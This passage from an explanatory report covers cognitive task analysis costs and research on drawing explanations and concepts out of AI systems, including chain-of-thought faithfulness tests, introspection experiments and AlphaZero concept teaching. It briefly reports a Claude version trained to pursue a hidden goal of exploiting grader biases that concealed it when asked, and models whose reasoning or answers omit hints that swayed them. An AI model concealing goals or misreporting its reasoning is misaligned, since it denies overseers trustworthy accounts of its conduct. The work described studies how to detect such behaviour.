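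According to *Accelerated Expertise*, mastery takes years partly because difficult cases are rare and cases vary in irregular ways. Simulated problems can help with the rarity, but they seem less able to supply the variety, because a designer can only include what someone has already thought of. People also differ in how long they need, as *Training Derived from Expert Performers* (2021) points out, so there is no fixed ten-year requirement that a better course could cut in half.

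The book cites an estimate that established methods are adequate for about 85 per cent of military jobs, and its authors see a greater need for people who can work well unsupervised than for more top experts. Bringing beginners to that level a year sooner is a more modest goal, but it may be worth more. It would help most employers, and the Dutch and Sherlock results are much closer to that kind of improvement.

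Trainees also have to retain what they learn. Armed forces often train people to a high standard and then move them elsewhere, sometimes for three years or more, as when a combat pilot goes to a desk job at the Pentagon. Pilots' skills fade quickly, and retraining them is expensive. Even people who stay in the job can get worse at difficult tasks they never practise.

Hoffman and Feltovich found that people generally remember more when practice is spread out, and transfer a skill better when they have practised on varied problems. Making the early stages harder can lower performance at first and improve it later. A test on the last day of a course can therefore favour the version that leads to worse performance later. If a designer shortens a course by removing the difficult, varied practice, trainees may reach the pass mark sooner and forget more by the following year. Sherlock's retest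 after five to six months is valuable for this reason, and the shortened Dutch course seems to have had no such retest.

### What an analysis costs

Experts' time is often the scarcest resource in a cognitive task analysis. The people worth interviewing are the ones their colleagues most need at work, and even the Air Force had few of them. Three senior technicians joined Gott's laboratory for the Sherlock project. The research behind the tutor took more than ten years and involved hundreds of airmen, although much of that effort went into developing PARI itself, which later users didn't have to repeat.

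Analysts usually spend many more hours than any one expert, because they also prepare, transcribe, code, merge and rewrite. An organisation can save on outside specialists by teaching its own staff to do the interviews. Gore, Banks and McDowall (2018) describe a project in which three psychologists taught ACTA to 25 engineering experts in the petroleum additives business, who then interviewed their fellow experts. The engineers already understood the technical language, which the students in the ACTA evaluation had struggled with. But each interview then takes up the time of two experts instead of one.

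Tutoring software can add a lot to the cost, though tools have made it cheaper to build. Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2014) report that a system for building tutors without programming was four to eight times as cost-effective as earlier estimates for such tutors. The system reduces the cost of building a tutor, but someone still has to find out what the tutor should teach.

Lesgold gives an unusually favorable example of the return. His team's last tutor for the chip maker Intel cost about $70,000 to develop, and Intel saved about $80,000 the first time a trainee used what it taught. A first attempt would probably cost more, because this was the fifth generation of tutor his team had built. Also, few trainees work on machines where one good diagnosis saves that much.

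Budgets can easily leave out the cost of updating the training. The developers of the first Sherlock had entered every meter reading in advance and drawn the equipment's front panels in detailed computer graphics, so a change to the equipment could mean redoing both. Parker describes plans for the second version to use video of the real panels and simulated circuits that could produce readings by rule, partly so that Air Force staff could maintain it themselves. The general strategy in structured troubleshooting should need less upkeep, because it doesn't depend on any particular machine. When the navy buys a new radar, only the breakdown of the system into parts has to change.

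### A break-even example

Suppose a company uses CTA to revise a 30-hour course. The figures here are invented, but someone planning a project can replace them with their own.

- Five experts give eight hours each, at $150 an hour: $6,000.
- An analyst spends 300 hours on the interviews, analysis and new materials, at $80 an hour: $24,000.
- Updates cost $6,000 in each of the following two years: $12,000.

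The total over three years is $42,000. If an hour of training costs $50 per trainee, including a share of the instructor's pay, the number of trainees needed to recover the money depends heavily on how much shorter the course becomes.

| Reduction in the course | Saving per trainee | Trainees needed over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours (a third, as in the Dutch case) | $500 | 84 |
| 3 hours (a tenth) | $150 | 280 |
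| None | $0 | Time savings never cover the cost |

This favors CTA because it assumes the company would otherwise leave the course unchanged. Suppose an ordinary revision would cost $12,000 over the same period and cut five hours. CTA would then cost $30,000 more and save five more hours, worth $250 per trainee, so even with the full Dutch reduction, the company would need 120 trainees to recover the extra cost.

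Small programmes have to rely on better performance to recover the cost. A repair shop that trains ten people a year would save $15,000 over three years if the course were a third shorter, which leaves $27,000 to recover. If each part that technicians replace unnecessarily costs $1,000, the 30 trainees would have to avoid 27 such replacements, or about one each. That seems achievable, because Sherlock's trainees replaced far fewer parts on the test problems, but neither evaluation counted the parts they replaced at work.

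## Asking an AI system how it reaches its decisions

CTA assumes that the expert is a person, but an AI system can also be better at a task than anyone who supervises it. An overseer, a person responsible for judging whether an AI system's output or plan is acceptable, can check a plan that uses familiar ideas much as a senior doctor checks a junior doctor's plan. But if the plan rests on concepts that no person holds, someone has to make those concepts explicit before anyone can judge it.

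In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and it went on to win the game. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that the program may have recognised a general pattern that people had not thought of, and says that nobody yet understands what that pattern was. Anyone asked to approve the move in advance would have had little basis for judging it.

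### How a model differs from a human expert

Questioning an AI model is the counterpart of interviewing a nurse or a fire commander, but the conditions are very different.

| | Human expert | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Time for questions | A few hours | Almost unlimited |
| Repeating a case with one cue changed | The expert remembers the first answer | The model can start afresh each time |
| Looking inside | The analyst has only words and behaviour | Researchers with access can record and alter internal activity |
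| Vocabulary | Mostly shared with the learner | Possibly no word for the concept |
| Checking the account | Colleagues can review it | No human expert may be able to |
| Reason to mislead | Usually little | Possibly some, depending on its training |

A large advantage of studying an AI system is that cases can be repeated many times. The invented nurse who rated eight babies would soon tire of rating more, but an analyst could collect thousands of ratings from a model, changing one sign at a time.

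Examining a model's internal activity can also reveal things that questioning it doesn't. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of Claude, the company's language model, whose training had given it a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the automated graders used in that training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but researchers found signs of it in the model's internal activity.

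The lack of shared vocabulary is harder to deal with. A fire commander and a trainee both know what a groaning floor is, even if only the commander knows what it means. Hewitt and colleagues expect machine concepts to differ from human ones even when they look alike, as with a model's idea of a positive review. They argue that systems that outperform people will widen the gap between machine and human concepts, though others think it will close as models improve. A wider gap seems likely for a program that learned a game by playing it, but less certain for a language model that learned from human writing.

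When a model uses a concept that nobody else knows, an analyst can't ask a colleague whether the model's account sounds right, but can still test whether the account matches what happens inside the model or predicts what the model will do next.

### An explanation that didn't match the calculation

Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and compared its internal activity with its own account. They found two calculations running in parallel. One approximated the answer, and the other worked out its last digit. The model combined them to get 95. But when asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which involves carrying the 1.

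Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. If so, it borrowed a common theory to explain itself, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. It also resembles the physicists whose explanations didn't match their own predictions. The school method it described gives the right answer, so nobody could have discovered that the explanation was wrong by checking the arithmetic.

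This is only one case. Anthropic says that the method for looking inside the model captures only a fraction of its computation, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result even for a prompt of tens of words. An overseer therefore could not check a long plan this way.

### How often written reasoning mentions a hint

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a think-aloud protocol. Researchers can test whether this reasoning includes what affected the answer by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it.

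Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 models with public weights acknowledged in their written reasoning that a hint had influenced their answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of several hints. For any given question, all the hints pointed to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. The five written hints produced 10,276 such switches. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. A second method searched the reasoning for key phrases, such as a reference to the professor mentioned in a hint, and had three other models judge the remaining cases.

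| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data accompanying the question gives the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
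| Someone got the answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases by Claude's judgment and 82.6 per cent by the second method. The gap was widest for the professor's opinion, which the reasoning nearly always mentioned but, in Claude's judgment, treated as a reason for the answer only about half the time. An overseer who only checks whether a model has mentioned a cue may therefore learn little about how much the cue affected the answer.

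The rates also varied between models, from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent as judged by Claude, and larger models were not reliably better. Young notes that the hints were unusually explicit, which may have made models more likely to mention them.

Some of the apparent omissions may be cases where the model changed its answer by chance. Young also moved the wrong answer to the first position, a test much like Nisbett and Wilson's with the stockings, and models switched to it only 186 times. If about that many of the 650 switches in the first row were also chance, the true rate of acknowledgment there would be closer to 50 per cent than 35.5. Young didn't score the reasoning for the position test, so the study can't show whether models acknowledge that kind of influence more often than shoppers did.

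Someone who reads only the final answer will learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases, but the final answer did so in only 28.6 per cent. Young calls this suppression. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

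### Whether explanations help predict what a model will do

An explanation can leave things out and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps predict its decision in a similar case. Eighteen models classified cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained each answer. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets.

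They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the gain would be 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations improved predictions for every model but left most errors uncorrected.

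Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with a model's own explanation and 31.7 per cent with another model's. The difference is evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack, but another model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

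Some explanations were worse than none, and depending on the model, between about 6 and 15 per cent led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again killing the men. The explanation sounds principled, and nobody could have discovered this pattern from it, but rerunning the case with one change revealed it.

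Explanations seem to help people too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. People did better when they could see the model's explanation of an earlier answer. But the explanation always came in the second phase, so practice may account for some of the improvement, as with the prompts in the surgical interviews.

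These tests used questions that people understand. For example, a predictor who reads that a patient's age mattered already knows what age is. An explanation that depended on a concept the predictor didn't know might be accurate and still not help.

### What models can report about their internal states

Newer experiments test more directly whether a model has any access to its own processing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used concept vectors, directions in a neural network's internal activity that each stand for one concept. To find a vector for "all capitals", Lindsey recorded a model's activity on text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control text. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

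Lindsey requires more than a correct answer before calling this introspection:

- The report must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would produce a different report.
- The model must not have worked the answer out from its own earlier output.
- The model must have registered the state before describing it. If an injection simply makes a model more likely to say "love", it may answer "I am thinking about love" without having noticed anything.

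Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models tested. When the concept was injected at the most favourable strength and place, they noticed it and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". He also did not directly demonstrate the last requirement. Even when a model named the concept correctly, it often added details that nobody could verify.

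A model might also pass this test by noticing only that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept but nothing was injected. Four models with public weights often called these cases injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that reported tampering whenever internal activity passed a threshold would often be right without any understanding of the state. They couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's models, because outsiders have no access to those models' internal activity.

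The most recent work shows how much the result depends on the test. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model called OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences, altered its internal processing of one, and asked it which sentence was affected. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. The model was right 89.6 per cent of the time when the researchers made the change at the network's first layer, but only 37.7 per cent of the time when they made it six layers later.

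A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity identified the sentence 99.1 per cent of the time in the first-layer version. It was already 98.3 per cent accurate early in the model's training, when the model's own answers were no better than guessing. So information can be present and easy to read from outside before the model can report it. The classifier's accuracy also means that a high score by the model may only show that it can report something very obvious. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success on this task need not mean that a model has wider access to its own computation.

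Other recent results are mixed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports a change and where it reports it, which is evidence of a causal link between a model's internal states and its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that injecting a state representing pain changed models' behaviour, and that the state was still detectable at the point where the answer formed. When questioned, however, the models reported the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control conditions. After training, a model could name the state without error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes the overall evidence on models' special access to their own states as mixed.

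A model with a perfect score on these tests might still be unable to explain why one plan is better than another, which is much harder than noticing that someone has altered sentence four. For now, a model's account is best treated like an expert's, as a source of hypotheses to test on new cases, although the tests cost less to run on a model.

### A model that teaches through dialogue

In a CTA, the analyst works out what the learner needs, and the expert only answers questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving much of the analyst's work to the model. The model would teach people about itself through a long conversation, keeping track of what each person knows and has misunderstood. It would also offer explanations without being asked, which would help people learn about concepts they don't know exist.

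One imaginary example is based on AlphaZero, the chess program whose concepts researchers have taught to grandmasters. A version that could talk might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It could then introduce a new concept, called "super_chess_37", through puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. The player could ask questions, and the model would adjust the next puzzle. At the end, it could write a summary for other people to check.

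This approach depends on the model's honesty. Kim and colleagues concede that it suits cooperative models and may miss important behaviour in deceptive ones. For high-stakes uses, such as checking for hidden goals, they think methods for inspecting the model's internals may work better. They also suggest combining the two, by altering the internals during the conversation and seeing whether the model's explanations still fit. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it doesn't control.

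A related difficulty affects cooperative models too. A teacher who knows what a student finds convincing can use that to correct a mistake or to make a weak explanation persuasive. The student may feel equally well taught either way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's picture of the user could change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

The proposal is also hard to test, because every learner has a different conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of some human learners, while still measuring whether people do better at a real task. They give hypothetical examples and report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that people would learn more this way than from an ordinary explanation.

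### New words for machine concepts

Before a model can discuss a concept that has no name, it needs some way to refer to it. Hewitt and colleagues argue for inventing new words. They compare relying on long descriptions in ordinary language to doing without the word "house". People could manage, but they would have to describe a house every time and couldn't easily form "houseboat". A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as the human one it resembles.

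*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train such a word. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new word and give it the embedding of an unrelated existing word. They then collect questions that end with a request for "a [new word] answer", each paired with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, until the model favours the responses that show the concept. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

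The experiment used Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and seven simple concepts. Each new word was trained on 2,100 examples and tested on 100 other questions. The scores show how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples each method closed. For example, when the concept was single-sentence answers, normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98 per cent of that gap, which means answers averaged about two sentences.

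The researchers also asked the model what each word meant, although it had seen only examples and never a definition. A stronger model summarised the first model's replies to a set of questions, and the researchers put this summary in the prompt in place of the word.

| Concept | New word | Description based on the model's replies | Best single synonym from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
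| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering answers | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked nearly as well as the words, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask a model about a concept. Testing whether a description works is also better than asking whether it sounds right. The test resembles that of the chick-sexing sheet, except that the novice here is the same model that gave the description.

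When Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of an early version of the single-sentence word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on a different Google model, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because the models, unlike people, treat it as meaning "brief". A description can therefore pass the test on two models and still be uninformative to a person.

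A description can also produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. The description for wrong answers scored 127 per cent, but it told the model to reply with random words, cut sentences short and make spelling mistakes. Although those instructions produce wrong answers, a person who read them would not guess that the word meant "incorrect".

Most of these concepts were human ones that the researchers taught to the model. The researchers came closer to a machine concept with a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. The small model produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when asked with the new word, compared with 28 per cent when given five examples instead. In the earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for what an older Gemma model rated as good, using the responses it had scored highest and lowest. The model scored its own answers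 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for "extremely good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones. The favoured answer they print, a recipe for tiramisu, was effusive, and the disfavoured one refused to give a recipe.

These experiments tested how models responded to the words, not whether people could learn them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can have a name for a concept without understanding it. An overseer would need to see examples, learn to pick out new ones, and recognise when a plan depended on the concept.

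## Extracting AlphaZero's chess concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford searched its internal activity for concepts and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters through examples (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*). PNAS published a revised version of the paper in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

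Chess is a good place to try this. People have studied the game for centuries, so it is fairly clear what they already know, and programs have been stronger than any person for years.

One position from the study illustrates what the researchers were looking for. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1, planning to regroup on the other side of the board. This was slow and gave Black time to respond, but it was the only plan that kept White's advantage.

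### Finding a concept vector

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to explore possible lines of play and picks the most promising one. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. At layer 19, one of the two layers the researchers concentrated on, the list has 16,384 numbers.

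A concept vector is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in that position. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had already recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations with simple formulas.

For a human concept, researchers can label positions that have it and positions that don't. Nobody can supply labels for an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices. They compared the line of play it chose with one it had explored and rejected, and assumed that some concept was more present along the chosen line. They then looked for the vector that solves this problem:

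minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

- v is the concept vector.
- z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line.
- v·z is the score described above, the weighted sum of the activations.
- T is the number of moves in the line.
- ‖v‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the weights with any minus signs ignored.

Minimising the L1 norm pushes most of the weights to zero, so the vector depends on as few activations as possible. This fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. A vector of all zeros would also meet the condition as stated, so any practical version has to require a minimum gap between the two scores.

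Suppose that each position has only two activations, the lines are two moves long, and the minimum gap is 1.

| | Chosen line (z⁺) | Rejected line (z⁻) | Score of chosen line | Score of rejected line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After two moves | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The scores use v = (0.5, 0), which has an L1 norm of 0.5. The vector (1, 1) also keeps the chosen line ahead by at least 1 at both moves, but its norm is 2. No vector with a norm below 0.5 meets that condition, so (0.5, 0) is the answer. This vector gives no weight to the second activation, which is higher along the rejected line after one move and lower after two. If the first activation tracked how much space White controls, v would be a concept of space.

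In the full method, the researchers reverse the inequality when a plan works by preventing something. They skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might be arbitrary. They also compare the chosen line with lines that branch off from it a few moves later, because every extra comparison rules out some vectors that fit by accident.

To find concepts likely to be advanced, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the other.

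Finding a vector this way is weak evidence of a concept, because with 16,384 adjustable weights and far fewer comparisons, some vector will nearly always fit, even if it reflects only a coincidence in one position. The method therefore depends heavily on the steps applied to the candidate vectors next.

### Teaching a weaker network first

The first filter tests whether a candidate is teachable. The researchers looked for prototypes, meaning other positions where the same vector gives AlphaZero's chosen line the higher score throughout. In the toy example, a position with activations of (5, 0) along the chosen line and (2, 6) along the rejected one would qualify, because the lines score 2.5 and 1.

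They then needed a student that had learned chess but not the concept. They used the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's first choice of move on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and measured how often the two agreed on the rest. If the vector had captured only a coincidence, this training should not improve agreement on the new positions.

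This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to the rule for choosing a student. Many candidates may therefore have failed because no version of AlphaZero was both strong enough at chess and unfamiliar enough with the concept to serve as a student, rather than because a student was trained on the concept and failed to learn it.

The students learned the surviving concepts quickly. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played the test positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary training.

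The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that the prototypes were teaching something specific. Those students improved much less on the concept's test positions than the students trained on prototypes. But they also improved less on random test positions, so some of what students learned from the prototypes was evidently useful for chess in general and not specific to the concept.

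### Checking that the concept is new

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with games between human grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through the network and counted the independent directions in the activations, meaning directions that no combination of the others can reproduce. AlphaZero's games produced more of them in both layers studied, with 8,269 against 7,857 at layer 19 and 6,771 against 6,544 at layer 23. The positions showed no such difference before they entered the network, so the researchers took the extra directions as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack.

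They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set of games. Suppose the main direction is (0.8, 0.6) in AlphaZero's games and (0.6, 0.8) in human games, and the concept vector is (0.5, 0) as before. The closest multiple of the AlphaZero direction is (0.32, 0.24), an error of 0.3. The closest multiple of the human direction is (0.18, 0.24), an error of 0.4. The novelty score is the human error minus the AlphaZero error, here 0.1. The researchers repeated this with different numbers of directions and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error every time.

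This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. So of every 1,000 candidates, 24 were teachable, and about 17 of those also counted as novel.

"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. The researchers extracted the vectors from AlphaZero's games, so those games would probably fit the vectors somewhat better than human games do, whatever the vectors represented. The score also measures what appears in human games, and a player may know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, and that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones such as sacrificing material.

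*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence that strong chess networks move away from human concepts. The researchers studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level, and could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. These results don't show what replaced the human concepts, or whether a person could learn it.

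### The grandmaster study

The four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all hold or have held world championship titles. The researchers chose players at this level because they thought only people at the limit of human knowledge would be ready to learn something beyond it. The published scores are anonymous.

Each grandmaster worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. No two grandmasters had the same concepts.

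1. In the first phase, which took two hours, they gave the move they would play in each position and explained their thinking.
2. In the second, which took one hour, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's move and the lines of play it had calculated.
3. In the third, which took two hours, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. They counted a correct move as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong, according to the 2023 preprint.

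| Grandmaster | Before | After | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 to 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 to 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 to 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 to 44 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | |

The preprint reports percentages. With four puzzles per concept, these imply that each player had 12 or 16 puzzles in a phase, and that the total rose from 13 to 24 correct out of 52. The counts in the PNAS version confirm this inference except for one puzzle. They give the fourth grandmaster 7 out of 15 in the last phase, which would be 47 per cent. But the article still puts this player's gain at 6 points, which fits 7 out of 16.

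Overall, the grandmasters solved a quarter of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and nearly half of the new ones afterwards.

### One concept learned and one not

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept in the first phase and two of four in the last. Schut and colleagues print two of the puzzles this player missed.

In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, so the only difference is Black's pawn. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White stands better after this trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be lost if the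 pawn had not moved.

In the second puzzle, AlphaZero played a quiet move, queen to d2. The grandmaster later explained that this protects one of White's pawns, keeps a Black knight out of e4 and prepares to push the b-pawn. Pushing it means sacrificing a pawn in front of White's king, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

Both plans start with a quiet move that makes an unusual sacrifice possible later. The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, but that description would fit a good deal of strong chess. They concede that it may not capture the concept fully and that the link between the examples may not be immediately clear. They also compared the vector with known concepts and found connections with controlling space and recapturing pieces. These connections give some idea of what the vector represents,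 but not enough for a player to know what to look for.

The improvement on this concept could easily be luck. If the player could solve exactly two of the eight puzzles all along, a random split would put both in the last phase 21 per cent of the time.

The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. AlphaZero's solutions to the puzzles for this concept include the pawn moves g4 and a4, on opposite sides of the board. Players advance pawns for many ordinary reasons, so a few examples may not be enough to show which reason AlphaZero's moves shared. Of the 13 concepts in the study, players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

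### How firm the numbers are

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how much an average is likely to vary by chance, and this one looks too small. The total gain was 11 puzzles over 13 concepts. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two. Any set of whole-number changes that fits these figures has a standard error of at least about 0.32.

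With a standard error of 0.32, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept. The result is still statistically significant on these assumptions, but much less certain than it appears from the published figure, and it would be weaker if the changes varied more between concepts.

The first grandmaster, who went from zero correct answers to five, also accounts for almost half of the overall gain of 11. A score of zero can't fall, so some of that rise may just be recovery from a bad first round. The other three together went from 13 out of 40 to 19 out of 39, a difference that chance alone could plausibly explain.

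### Other reasons the scores might have risen

The study had no control group, which is a more serious limitation than its size. The grandmasters had spent two hours on an unusual kind of puzzle and another hour reading the answers, so they might have done better on the next set whichever positions they had studied.

In particular, they may have learned what sort of answer to expect. After seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move was wrong, a strong player could reject that move and look for something quieter or stranger, without learning any of the individual concepts. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but reply that players at this level already search for moves that aren't obvious, so the effect should be smaller than with weaker players. That is reasonable, but these players had just missed three-quarters of the puzzles, and the one example printed in detail shows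 a grandmaster choosing the natural move.

The researchers tested for general learning in their neural networks by training some on random positions, and found a good deal of it. They could have run a similar check on people without recruiting more grandmasters. Each player could have studied solutions for only two of their concepts and then taken the final test on all of them. If scores had risen just as much on the concepts they hadn't studied, the improvement would have come from general learning.

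The puzzles before and after the teaching had to be different because the players had seen the solutions to the first set. Splitting the puzzles at random prevents deliberate bias, but with only four in each set, one set can easily be harder than the other. The researchers mention this, and also that players may have overthought some positions.

The researchers also counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, and they didn't remove positions where another move was nearly as good, so a grandmaster could lose a point for a sound choice. In one case a grandmaster disputed AlphaZero's move, which led to a draw. The researchers themselves considered some of the puzzles uninstructive. AlphaZero is so much stronger than its students that agreeing with it is usually a good sign, but more agreement doesn't necessarily mean stronger play, which nobody measured.

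*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, raises a different objection: players often know an idea and see it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. The bishop puzzle fits this explanation. Provoking a pawn move to create a weakness is an old idea, and the hard part is seeing, several moves ahead, that the queen sacrifice works with the pawn on h6 and fails without it. On this view, the grandmasters lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate, and there may have been no new concept to learn.

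The article's explanation of why the players missed that move is probably the better one. It explains less well why scores went up, since nobody becomes a much better calculator in an afternoon. But knowing which strange lines to calculate is a large part of chess skill, and the grandmasters may have learned some of that from AlphaZero. Any set of surprising solutions would also make players more alert to odd moves in general, and the study can't separate the two effects.

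### Learning without a description

The grandmasters saw no names or descriptions of the concepts, and no labels showing which puzzles belonged together. They saw four solved examples of each concept, mixed with examples of two or three others. The researchers chose this method because chess players already learn from puzzles, and because a bad explanation could spoil a good concept. They also argue that any description in ordinary language would make a new concept sound like an old one.

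This makes the improvement more impressive if it is real, but it also means that nobody knows what the players learned. When Biederman and Shiffrar described how male and female chicks differ, anyone could check the description against a new photograph. A grandmaster who now plays more like AlphaZero has no such description to pass on, only the puzzles. The free-form comments help a little, since players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but a player can find a move novel without being able to say when it applies.

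The researchers call the study a proof of concept, say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one, and note that the players had limited time. They suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would be a step towards teaching through dialogue. They also point out that their method finds only concepts that a simple weighted sum can represent, and that it looks for only one concept per plan, though a plan may involve several.

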